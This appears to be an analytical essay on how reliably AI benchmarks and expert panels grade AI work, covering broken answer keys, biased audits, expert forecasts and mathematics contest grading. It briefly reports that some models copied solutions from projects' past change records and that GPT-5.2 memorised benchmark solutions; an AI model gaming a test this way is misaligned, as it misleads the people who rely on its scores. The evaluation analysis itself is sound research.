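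A question with a wrong answer key will almost always pass this filter, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong key, and the models correctly answer 80% of the other 950. The filter keeps 190 sound questions and all 50 bad ones, which raises the share of bad questions from 5% to 21%. The real filter was about as strict, since more than 70,000 attempts produced some 13,000 questions that passed.

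Reviewers with graduate degrees then had to find the bad questions. Each question got one to three reviews in the first round, and organisers or trained reviewers made the final selection in the second round. But the instructions didn't require a reviewer to verify the full explanation of an answer if that would take more than five minutes.

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, tried the exam's chemistry and biology questions and noticed answers that looked wrong. It then audited all 321 text-only questions in those subjects with one of its agents and independent experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the rest depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology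 answers are wrong* gives a more exact figure of 29%, or about 93 questions, which is 3.7% of the exam. The audit provides no error rate for mathematics, which makes up 41% of the exam.

Specialists could have caught some of these errors with more time. One question asked how long a single-dose ampoule remains usable after someone punctures it in a sterile environment, and the official answer was one hour. FutureHouse and an outside expert read the American pharmacy standard as allowing an hour for vials but not for ampoules. A pharmacist could have looked this up, though perhaps not in five minutes. Another question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, of which scientists have made only five atoms. Many chemists would have known to object, since theorists expect oganesson to be a solid.

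The exam's organisers responded by reviewing biology, chemistry and health questions themselves. In a revised version of their paper, Phan and colleagues put the rate of expert disagreement at about 18%, or 25% if one expert's objection is enough to count a question as disputed. The higher figure is close to FutureHouse's result. They argue that similar disagreement is normal in difficult expert-level tests and cite research on how often physicians disagree. This is a fair objection to calling every disputed answer wrong, but it doesn't fit well with the later *Nature* paper, in which the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) still describe every question as having a known solution that is "unambiguous and easily verifiable".

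### When checking an answer takes days

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for Epoch AI, a research organisation. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days, so a five-minute check would be of little use. Software compares the model's final answer with the answer key. If the key is wrong, a correct solution is marked as a failure.

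In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid but wanted people to check them. It released a corrected version on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of the original 350 problems, of which Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12. The error rate was 43% for the 300 problems in the three easier tiers and 38% for the 50 hardest.

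The May notice counted fatal errors, while the June figure covers every problem that Epoch corrected or removed. Some errors leave the answer intact, so these figures don't mean that 42% of the answers were wrong. For example, one public sample problem contained a formula that made no sense as written. Its author fixed it after a reader pointed it out, but he thought that models had basically interpreted it as he intended.

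Anyone who read that problem closely could have noticed the faulty formula. A slip in the middle of a long derivation is much harder to find, because the reviewer has to redo the work. A model that can solve such problems can produce a second solution with little human effort. If it repeatedly reaches the same answer and that answer differs from the key, a mathematician knows which derivation to check. Epoch doesn't say how many of its corrections involved errors of this kind.

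### How auditing only disputed items skews the result

After the audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, mainly because models seemed to have memorised less of it. By July 2026, the best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That month, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

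OpenAI's auditors began with an automated filter, which flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated these by running code and tests, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the full set). Separately, five software engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). The estimate of 30% lies between these two results. But neither group examined the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. If one in ten of those were also broken, the engineers' figure would rise to 40%.

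| Benchmark | Items audited | Faulty among those audited | Faulty as a share of the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 | 59% | At least 16% |
| SWE-bench Pro, agents and researcher | 286 of 731 | 70% | At least 27% |
| SWE-bench Pro, engineers | 286 of 731 | 87% | At least 34% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 321 of 2,500 | 29% | At least 4% |
| FrontierMath | All 350 | 42% | 42% |

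The minimums in the last column assume that the auditors' verdicts were right. The way auditors choose items also determines which kinds of error they can find. Tasks that models fail tend to have tests that are too strict. Tests that are too lax accept wrong solutions, so the task looks like a success and nobody investigates it. The SWE-bench Pro filter examined the tests as well as the models' attempts, and the engineers named lax tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. The SWE-bench Verified audit, which started from failures, has no separate category for lax tests.

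Correcting an answer key only where the model disagrees with it also tends to favour the model. Suppose an exam has 1,000 questions, 100 of them with a wrong key. A model answers 90 of those 100 correctly and makes the same mistake as the key on the other ten. It also answers 700 of the 900 questions with correct keys correctly. Its true score is 79%, but the faulty key gives it 71%. Auditors check the 290 questions on which the model and the key differ. If they find all 90 wrong keys among them, the score rises to 80% rather than 79%, because the ten shared mistakes still count as correct. If they also wrongly side with the model on 20 of the 200 questions where the key was right, the score rises to 82%. They would then report 110 wrong keys, including 20 that were right, and miss ten that were wrong.

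Auditing a random sample of undisputed items as well would reduce this problem. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI could have also audited 60 randomly chosen tasks from the 362 it left out. If three of those had been faulty, the estimate for the whole benchmark would have been about 20%, with a plausible range of 17% to 26%.

### Who checks the auditors

In the SWE-bench Verified audit, the second team rechecked tasks that an engineer had flagged, but OpenAI does not describe a similar check of tasks that the engineers had cleared. Rechecking only flagged tasks removes false alarms but does not find faults that all the engineers missed, which is one reason to read 59.4% as a minimum even for the 138 tasks.

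For SWE-bench Pro, the gap between 200 and 249 broken tasks shows that at least one group of auditors made mistakes or that the groups applied different standards. OpenAI concludes that the agents' review was conservative, but the gap could also mean that the engineers flagged too many tasks. The engineers formed their own opinion before seeing the AI analysis, a sensible precaution against anchoring. However, every task they received had already failed an automated check, and if they knew this, they had reason to expect a fault. OpenAI could have mixed in tasks it knew to be sound and counted how many the engineers marked as broken, but it mentions no such control.

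Several of the auditors also had a stake in the result. OpenAI's models and FutureHouse's agents look better when their failures turn out to be the benchmark's fault. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety were defending their own exam. Epoch was auditing its own benchmark. OpenAI had funded that benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Some findings nevertheless went against the auditors' interests. Epoch had to correct or remove 42% of the benchmark's problems, and OpenAI published evidence that GPT-5.2 had memorised solutions.

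Readers need to trust the auditors more on some points than on others. Anyone with the pylint test file can confirm that it imports a function whose name does not appear in the description, and software can check a mathematical answer if someone writes out a formal proof. The ampoule question depends on how an expert reads a pharmacy standard, so readers have to weigh one expert's judgement against another's.

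## Expert verdicts compared with later outcomes

When experts disagree, a later outcome can sometimes settle the question, such as the result of an experiment, a researcher's trial of an idea, or a software project's decision to accept code. In the studies that have compared expert verdicts with such outcomes, experts' scores for research ideas hardly predicted how the ideas would turn out, and panels that chose between two ideas did no better than chance. But most of these studies tested how well experts forecast, which is a different skill from grading finished work.

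### How the comparison works

Experts record their verdicts before an outcome is known, and researchers later check the verdicts against that outcome. For example, lawyers might read 100 memos, each arguing that a client can win her case, and predict which clients will win. The researchers would then compare these predictions with the courts' rulings.

The simplest measure is the hit rate, the share of verdicts that the outcome confirms. A lawyer who correctly predicts the results of 70 out of 100 cases has a hit rate of 70%. That would show skill if the clients won half the cases, but if they won 70, she could have done as well by predicting a win every time.

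When experts give scores, researchers can calculate a rank correlation, which compares the experts' order with the final order. The usual version, Spearman's, is

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Suppose a panel ranks five research ideas from first to fifth, and after the experiments they finish second, first, third, fifth and fourth. Four ideas moved by one place, so the sum of d² is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. A value of 1 means the two orders match, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

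A panel can rank five ideas perfectly and still expect all of them to work when none does. If experts state probabilities, researchers can check for this by measuring calibration, which is how closely the probabilities match what happens. If a lawyer gives each of 50 clients an 80% chance of winning, about 40 should win.

The comparison is fair only if the experts' verdicts don't affect the outcome. If a laboratory assigns its best engineer to the idea with the highest score, the idea may succeed because of the engineer. Researchers also need to follow up ideas that the experts disliked, and the outcome should reflect the quality that the experts judged. Noise matters too, because it hides a real relationship:

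observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the scores × reliability of the outcome)

If both reliabilities are 0.5, a true correlation of 1 will appear as 0.5.

Bad forecasts are only weak evidence of bad grading, because later events can make a forecast wrong. A lawyer who calls a memo sound is grading work that already exists. If she predicts that the client will win, she may be wrong because a witness changes his story.

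### Research ideas before and after someone tried them

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, asked whether experts prefer research ideas written by people or by an AI system. They recruited 49 natural language processing researchers to write one idea each, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote competing ideas on the same topics. An AI model then rewrote all the ideas in a uniform style. In a small check, experts who tried to tell the human ideas from the AI ones were right 50% of the time, so the blinding was probably better than GDPval's.

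Seventy-nine reviewers, who earned $25 a review and spent about half an hour on each, scored the ideas from 1 to 10. They rated the AI's ideas as more novel, by 5.64 to 4.84. The AI's ideas also scored slightly higher for expected effectiveness and slightly lower for feasibility, but those differences could be due to chance.

The reviewers agreed little with one another. Si and colleagues repeatedly split each idea's reviewers into two groups, used one group's scores to find the best and worst quarters of the ideas, and checked whether the other group sorted them the same way. The groups matched 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The reviewers' overall scores closely followed their scores for excitement (a correlation of 0.85) and novelty (0.73) but barely correlated with their scores for feasibility (0.10).

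In a second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI's. Each researcher chose some topics, and the organisers randomly assigned them an idea from those topics, so nobody could choose an idea because it looked promising. The researchers spent 103 hours on average running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. A new panel of 58 experts reviewed the papers and code without knowing whether each idea came from a person or an AI.

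| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Ratings of the AI's ideas dropped significantly more than ratings of the human ideas on all four scores. The AI's ideas were rated higher on every score before the experiments but lower on every score afterwards, although the final differences could be due to chance. When the researchers treated all 181 reviews as independent, the human ideas' advantage became significant on every score in the table except novelty. But the four or five reviews of the same project are not independent, so the analysis that counts each idea once is safer.

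Luck explains some of the 1.9-point fall in the effectiveness score. The 24 AI ideas in the second study had averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, while the AI's ideas in the first study had averaged about 5.5. Ideas that get unusually high scores from a noisy panel tend to get lower ones from the next panel, even if nothing has changed. This could account for about half a point of the fall at most.

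The first panel's scores were also of little use for picking the better ideas within each group. The correlation between overall scores before and after the experiments was −0.09 for the AI's ideas and 0.16 for the human ones. For excitement scores, it was −0.32 and 0.21. These correlations are imprecise because the samples were small. With only 24 ideas, the −0.09 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.3. Noise in both sets of scores would also have made any real relationship look weaker.

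The reviewers' comments help explain the change. Before the experiments, many reviewers assumed that a method would work. One wrote that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict" and that the idea would deserve publication if the experiments succeeded. After the experiments, nearly all reviewers considered the measured performance, and they noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that the first panel had mostly overlooked. An expert could have discovered some problems without running any experiments. For example, one AI idea called for a dataset that doesn't exist.

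Six of the AI's ideas proposed recruiting people to judge the results, but the researchers who carried them out used automated evaluation to save time and money. In at least one case, a proposed study with native speakers had been a major reason for the idea's high excitement score. Leaving out all six ideas did not change the conclusions.

The second set of scores is still a panel's opinion, not ground truth. A method's novelty doesn't depend on whether it works, yet the AI's ideas lost a full point for novelty after the experiments. The finished papers may have shown the reviewers how little was new. Or disappointing results may have lowered the reviewers' opinion of the papers' other qualities, a halo effect like the one Hosking and colleagues found among crowdworkers. In the second review, the overall score correlated highly with all the others, which is consistent with a halo effect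 but doesn't prove it.

### Choosing the better of two ideas

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using measured results. The researchers collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules. The winner was the method that did better on more benchmarks in the original paper. An AI model wrote a summary of each method that left out its results, and people checked the test examples for mistakes.

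Twenty-five researchers, five for each of five topics, predicted the winners of 45 pairs. They spent about nine minutes on each prediction. The majority vote of five researchers was right on 22 pairs, or 48.9%, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

Individual experts matched their panel's majority 75.1% of the time, only slightly more often than they would have by chance. Each person's own vote counts towards the majority, so five people voting by coin toss would match it 69% of the time. The majority was right no more often than chance would predict.

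Wen and colleagues also picked the most accurate expert for each topic, and these five people together scored 60%. This is weak evidence that some experts have real skill, because the researchers chose them using the same pairs. If five people tossed coins for nine pairs, the luckiest would score about 69% on average. (Experts who tend to make the same choices have less chance of producing a lucky winner, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.)

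An AI model that the researchers had trained on 6,000 older pairs was right on 29 of the 45, seven more than the panel, a lead that could be luck. The same model scored 77% on the full test set of 1,585 pairs, and Wen and colleagues describe the 45 as challenging, so the experts might also have done better on typical pairs. They also report that experts often favoured the more mathematically complex idea when it was the worse one, which may be a systematic bias.

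Forty-five pairs are too few to measure modest skill. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a large set of similar pairs from public leaderboards. Researchers could also use those pairs for a bigger test of experts.

Neuroscientists did somewhat better on a different task. For *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) wrote a second version of each of 200 abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience*, changing the findings but keeping the background and methods. The altered version might reverse an increase or swap the roles of two brain regions. The outcomes were already known, but the experts had to identify the real result without looking it up.

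The 171 neuroscientists chose the real abstract 63.4% of the time. Accuracy rose only to 66.2% among the fifth of participants with the highest self-rated expertise on each item. If errors were independent, a majority vote of five experts with the average accuracy of 63.4% would be right about 74% of the time. Participants were right more often when they felt more confident. Luo and colleagues call this calibration, but it shows only that accuracy rose with confidence. Experts who said they were 90% sure might still have been right only 70% of the time.

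Language models averaged 81.4% on the same test, BrainBench, but this may be weak evidence of who forecasts better. Both abstracts include a result, so a test-taker can look for the version that reads more naturally. Wen and colleagues call the task easy and point out that even a small fine-tuned model scores above 80%. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on backwards text also did well, so success does not require reading as a scientist does. However, the models that Luo and colleagues tested did much worse when shown only the sentences with the altered results, which suggests that they were using the background and methods.

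### Forecasts of developers' speed

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared several groups' forecasts with the results of a randomised trial. For the trial, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR recruited 16 programmers to do 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin toss determined whether the programmer could use AI tools on each task.

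Before the coin toss, the programmers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. On average, they expected AI to reduce the time by 24%. The researchers also asked outside experts to predict the trial's result and offered them money for accurate forecasts. Thirty-four economists predicted a reduction of 39%, and 54 machine-learning experts predicted 38%. Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI.

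All three groups were wrong in the same direction, so combining their forecasts would not have helped. Yet the programmers' forecasts of how long individual tasks would take correlated with the actual times, at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. The programmers could tell fairly well which tasks would take longer but misjudged how AI would affect the times, an error these correlations don't measure.

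After the trial, the programmers estimated that AI had saved them 20% of their time, which was 39 percentage points away from the measured result. Their estimate was closer to a grade than to a forecast because the work was already done. But they were judging their own speed rather than the quality of someone else's output, so the trial doesn't show how accurately they would have graded code.

### Maintainers reviewing code

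A later study from the same organisation did test grading. METR (2026) hired four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers decide which changes an open-source project accepts. The four reviewed 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes), about 90% of which had passed the benchmark's tests.

The researchers mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had previously accepted. They told the maintainers that some patches were written by people, but not which ones. The maintainers accepted 68% of the 47, which is their sensitivity if the original decisions were correct. The plausible range is about 55% to 81%.

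Many of the rejections were probably over small points, since the maintainers judged the human-written patches to be, on average, 90% of the way to acceptable. The maintainers also worked without the projects' usual automated checks, and the original programmers had often revised their patches in response to feedback before anyone accepted them. However, a maintainer who recognised an old patch may have been more willing to accept it.

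To allow for this strictness, METR divides each AI model's acceptance rate by 68%. If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores averaged 24 points lower than their automated test scores, and about half of the patches that passed the tests were not good enough to accept. Without the human-written patches for comparison, METR would have reported a gap of 35 points, part of which came from the maintainers' strictness rather than the quality of the AI's patches.

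Dividing by the sensitivity is correct only if the maintainers never accept a bad patch. If they rejected only 90% of bad patches (a specificity of 90%), the usual correction for grading errors would change the same 34% to 41%, not 50%. METR could have estimated the specificity by adding patches with planted errors, but its controls were all patches that a project had accepted.

The table separates the studies that tested grading from those that tested forecasting.

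| Study | Skill tested | Outcome | Experts' result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | Both (novelty is a grade, expected effectiveness a forecast) | A second panel's scores | Correlations from −0.32 to 0.21 |
| Wen and colleagues | Forecasting | Benchmark results | 48.9% right by majority vote |
| Luo and colleagues | Forecasting | Published findings | 63.4% right individually |
| Becker and colleagues | Forecasting | Measured working time | 24% to 39% less time expected; 19% more measured |
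| METR | Grading | Projects' earlier decisions | 68% of accepted patches accepted again |

### Testing only what the experts liked

Si and colleagues tested ideas regardless of their scores. Most laboratories can't afford to do that, so they test only the ideas their experts recommend. This distorts estimates of the experts' accuracy, a problem statisticians call verification bias.

Suppose experts read 100 research ideas and like 20 of them. A laboratory tests only those 20, and 10 work. The experts' precision, the share of the ideas they liked that work, is 50%. Their sensitivity, the share of all working ideas that they liked, is unknown because nobody tested the other 80.

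| Disliked ideas that would have worked | Precision | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 80 | 50% | 100% | 89% |
| 8 of 80 | 50% | 56% | 88% |
| 40 of 80 | 50% | 20% | 80% |

The laboratory sees the same ten successes in every row. In the first row, the experts found every good idea. In the second, they found ten of 18. In the last, half of the ideas they liked and half of those they disliked would work, so choosing at random would have been just as good.

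The remedy is to test some of the disliked ideas as well. Suppose the laboratory picks 20 of the 80 at random and two of them work. Of the 40 ideas it has now tested, 12 worked, and the experts had liked ten of those. This gives a sensitivity of 83%, which is too high because the laboratory tested all the liked ideas but only a quarter of the others. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction for this in 1983, for medical tests whose results doctors check in only some patients:

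sensitivity = (L × l) / (L × l + D × d)

L is the share of all ideas that the experts liked, and D is the share they disliked. The lowercase letters are the shares of each group's tested ideas that worked. In the example, 0.2 × 0.5 is 0.10 and 0.8 × 0.1 is 0.08, so the sensitivity is 0.10/0.18, or 56%.

The correction assumes that, among ideas with the same verdict, the choice of which to test is unrelated to whether they would work. Suppose the laboratory instead tests the 20 disliked ideas that its staff find most promising, and five of them work. Applying that 25% success rate to all 80 disliked ideas gives an estimate of 20 that would work and a sensitivity of 33%. If only eight of the 80 would have worked, the correct sensitivity is still 56%. If the laboratory has recorded what influenced its choice, an analyst can group the ideas by those factors, apply the formula to each group and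 combine the results.

A small sample also leaves a lot of uncertainty. If two out of 20 randomly chosen disliked ideas work, the share of all disliked ideas that work could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 32%, and the experts' sensitivity anywhere from about 91% down to 28%.

METR's study of maintainers has a similar gap, although automated tests determined which patches the maintainers reviewed. The main analysis assumes that the maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. As a check, the maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches for 27 tasks and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one task (3.7%). Correcting for this rate hardly changed the results.

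But the true rate at which maintainers would accept patches that fail the tests could plausibly be as high as 19%, and METR had not selected the 31 patches at random. Suppose 60 of a model's 100 patches pass the tests and maintainers would accept 30 of those. They would also accept one or two of the 40 failing patches if the rate is 3.7%, or seven or eight if it is 19%. METR considers a low rate reasonable partly because people had screened the benchmark for unfair tests, but OpenAI's later audit found that many unfair tests remained.

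People can also cause this kind of bias by deciding what to submit. METR repeated its trial of programmers' speed, this time with newer tools. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that programmers kept some tasks out of the new trial because they expected AI to speed up that work. If they were right, the trial missed the tasks where AI helped most and understated AI's effect.

### Noisy, late and indirect outcomes

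A measured outcome can be wrong too. Suppose an expert is right about 80% of ideas, but one trial in five gives the wrong result because the person running it makes a mistake or gets lucky. The expert's verdict will match the trial's result 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and even a perfect expert's verdict would match it only 80% of the time. In their second study, Si and colleagues had each idea tried only once, so they can't tell how often a repeat would have given a different result.

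Outcomes also tend to arrive after developers have replaced the AI system. The AI's research ideas came from a 2024 model, and the results appeared in June 2025. METR's review of patches appeared in March 2026 and includes no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5. AI tools can change enough in that time to reverse a conclusion. In its follow-up to the trial of programmers' speed, METR (2026) estimated that AI now reduced working time by 18% for the original programmers who returned (range 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for new recruits (range 15% less to 9% more). The programmers' original forecast of a 24% reduction was badly wrong for the tools of early 2025 but might have been nearly right a year later.

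Outcomes from an older system's work can still show how accurately graders judged that work, but the graders may be more or less accurate on the current system's work.

The outcome may also depend on things the experts were never asked to judge. A client can lose despite an excellent memo, and a good research idea can fail because the person who tries it writes poor code. Si and colleagues checked for this by asking reviewers to score the quality of each project's code and how closely the project followed the original idea. Code quality averaged 3.58 out of 5 for both human and AI ideas, and the scores for following the original idea also differed little. However, people spent an average of 113 hours carrying out the human ideas, compared with 94 hours for the AI ideas. The extra time may have improved the results, or the human ideas may have needed more work.

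A study that assigns only one researcher to each idea cannot separate the idea's quality from the researcher's skill. Having two researchers try each idea independently would help but would be expensive. Si and colleagues paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or about $2,700 for a typical project before computing costs, compared with $25 for a review of the original idea.

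## Contests and tests run by outsiders

Later outcomes are slow and expensive to collect. A cheaper way to check a developer's own panel is to have outsiders grade the work, for example by entering the model in a contest the developer doesn't run. The organisers choose the judges and apply one marking scheme to every entry, so the developer can't pick lenient graders or adjust the criteria after seeing its model's answers.

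Some contests also have human entrants, which makes a score easier to interpret. Suppose a developer's panel of lawyers passes 71% of its model's memos. A bar association then mixes those memos with memos by newly qualified lawyers, and its judges pass 50% of the model's memos and 60% of the human ones. Even if these judges are stricter than the developer's panel, the model's ten-point deficit is still informative as long as the judges can't tell which memos are the model's.

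Outside judges still make the same kinds of mistakes as a paid panel, and their accuracy is just as hard to measure.

### Two claims to an Olympiad gold medal

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had earned a gold medal score by solving five of the six. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* gives OpenAI's score as 35 out of 42, and Google's was the same. The Olympiad's official coordinators, who also mark the students' work, graded Google's proofs. OpenAI paid three former medallists, who graded each of its model's proofs separately and then agreed on a score.

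Thang Luong of Google DeepMind objected that the Olympiad has an internal marking guideline and that nobody could claim a medal without being graded against it. The threshold for gold was 35, so losing a single point would have meant silver. OpenAI said its graders were outsiders who understood how the Olympiad is marked. It also said the organisers had offered it only a test with proofs in a formal language, which it declined because its model wrote in ordinary prose.

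The missing guideline probably mattered less than the choice of graders. A guideline is most useful for deciding how many points an incomplete solution deserves, and OpenAI claimed full marks on five problems and none on the sixth. OpenAI published the proofs, so other mathematicians could look for gaps. But graders also have to decide whether a proof with a small omission counts as complete, and these graders were working for a company that wanted high scores. An agreed score doesn't show whether any of the three graders initially wanted to deduct a point.

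A similar dispute followed OpenAI's claim in 2023 that GPT-4 had scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam. Half of the exam is multiple choice and the other half is written. The researchers who tested GPT-4 graded its written answers themselves instead of giving them to trained bar examiners. In 2024, the legal researcher Eric Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but questioned the essay marks, because the researchers had not followed the official grading procedure. He also objected that the comparison group included many people who had already failed the exam. He estimated that GPT-4 was below the 69th percentile of candidates at a more typical sitting.

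### A contest without a marking scheme

Olympiad problems are written for students, and their solutions are known. First Proof, a project started by 11 mathematicians, takes questions from the research of its organisers and other mathematicians. Somebody has answered each question but not yet published the answer. The first batch, in February 2026, had ten questions with proofs of about five pages or less. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) has no formal grading scheme. A question can have several correct proofs, so a human expert has to read each attempt, and the project had no funding.

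OpenAI therefore had to assess its own attempts. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "based on feedback from experts" at least six of the ten had a high chance of being correct. The company later withdrew one of these, the proof for problem 2, which left five. (The Sociable reports both counts but treats the list of five as the earlier one.) It is unclear from Pachocki's phrase how many experts read each proof or whether they agreed.

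It was also unclear how much of the work the model had done. The introduction to Kolda's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, a guest post by one of the organisers, quotes OpenAI's explanation that its staff had sometimes suggested retrying strategies that looked promising in earlier attempts. The introduction describes this as strictly against the rules, though the organisers had no way to enforce them. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, some of the solutions the organisers received were nearly impossible to check.

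### How referees graded the second batch

Mathematicians formally graded the second batch, in June 2026. According to Nature, it was the first test to combine such grading with research-level problems that were absent from the training data. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026) ran every system themselves, with no human help once a run had started. They tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses, which are programs that call one or more AI models many times and check the results. Academic teams built the harnesses, which were ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus), Moonshot (UCLA) and Momus (Princeton). ProofCouncil produced nothing for one problem because of errors in OpenAI's service, so there were 39 proofs to grade instead of 40.

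The organisers recruited 30 referees, three for each problem, from specialists whom the problem's author had suggested. Two or three of them graded each proof, depending on how intricate the editors thought it was. That makes 78 to 117 reports, or about three or four for most referees. The referees met at Harvard for two days. If they finished grading there, each had between half and three-quarters of a day per proof.

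The proofs fell into four categories:

| Category | Meaning | Counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any remaining objections concern style | Yes |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct | Yes |
| Major revisions | A flaw that would take significant work to repair | No |
| Reject | A strategy that may not be salvageable | No |

Whether a proof passes depends on whether it needs minor or major revisions, and some referees asked the editors how to tell the two apart. The editors told them to imagine a mathematician in the field correcting the error. If a referee was so confident in the result that nobody would need to review the correction, the proof needed only minor revisions; otherwise it needed major ones. This rule is more precise than asking whether an error is serious, but referees still have to guess how easily somebody else could fix it.

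Graders could not rate a correct and comprehensible proof below "minor revisions", however poor its writing or citations. On problem 2, ProofCouncil adapted part of a published paper almost line by line, including its labels, without citing it. The proof passed, although Abouzaid and colleagues say a journal would probably have rejected it immediately. A pass therefore means the mathematics is right or easily corrected, which is a lower standard than being fit to publish.

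The handling of partial answers shows how much the grading depended on the referees' judgement. Problem 3 was to find the probabilities for which a certain inequality holds, and even the human solution covers only part of the range. ProofCouncil missed the main idea of that solution but settled some other cases, including a family that appeared to be new, and all three referees passed its answer with minor revisions. Problem 4 was to prove one specific result. ProofCouncil made real progress and stated clearly that its proof was unfinished, and the editors rejected it.

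### Who knew what, and who paid

The referees knew each system only by an animal codename, such as Ocelot or Badger. This hid which system had written a proof, but not that an AI had written it. The organisers had a human solution to every problem and could have mixed these in with the AI proofs, as METR did with human-written code in its study of maintainers. Without such controls, nobody can tell how often the same referees would have failed a mathematician's correct proof.

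Each referee could also read several answers to the same problem. One referee's report on problem 1 mentions another, similar AI solution. Even with random names, a mediocre proof may look better next to a hopeless one, and a referee who has found a gap in one proof will look for it in the next.

The editors combined the referees' recommendations into a single verdict, and they knew which system had written each proof. This knowledge would matter most where referees disagreed. The published summaries describe two disagreements, both over proofs by ProofCouncil. On problem 1, one referee called the proof essentially flawless and the other wanted minor revisions. On problem 8, the proof cited a crucial step as a known fact, but the citations did not support it. The referees thought the step was probably true but would take substantial work to prove, and they debated whether to ask for major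 revisions or reject the proof. The editors chose the harsher verdict both times, so these cases show no sign that they favoured ProofCouncil.

The referees' anonymity was also imperfect. One wrote that it was "pretty shocking" that a proof for problem 2 didn't cite the referee's own paper. That paper was by Richard Schwartz, who had contributed the problem, so he evidently refereed at least one answer to it. An author is well placed to spot copying from his own work, but also has a personal interest in whether others credit him.

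First Proof asked for unrestricted donations from companies whose systems it was considering, and received them from Anthropic and OpenAI. The money helped pay for writing the problems and grading the answers, including a modest research grant for each referee, but did not pay the editors or the foundation's board. OpenAI was both a donor and an entrant. Blinding makes it hard for a referee grateful for the grant to favour OpenAI's entry, particularly since ProofCouncil and Moonshot also ran mainly on OpenAI's models. It does not prevent bias in choosing which problems or systems to include. The organisers published the proofs, referee reports and logs, so outsiders can recheck the verdicts.

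The way the organisers chose the problems put the Momus team at a disadvantage, though probably by accident. They first tried the problems on several models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none of those models solved any of the final ten. Momus ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it faced problems that its own model had already failed. The organisers did not try ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, because it wasn't available on terms that would keep the problems private. The Momus team also reported technical faults in at least four of its calls to the model.

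### How far the referees agreed

The table counts the editors' verdicts on each system's proofs.

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 of 9 |
| Moonshot | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 of 10 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 of 10 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 of 10 |
| All | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 | 17 of 39 |

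Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that the best system got six or seven answers basically correct. The count may be uncertain because ProofCouncil never got to answer one of the problems. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved that problem on its own, and the organisers thought ProofCouncil would plausibly have solved it too.

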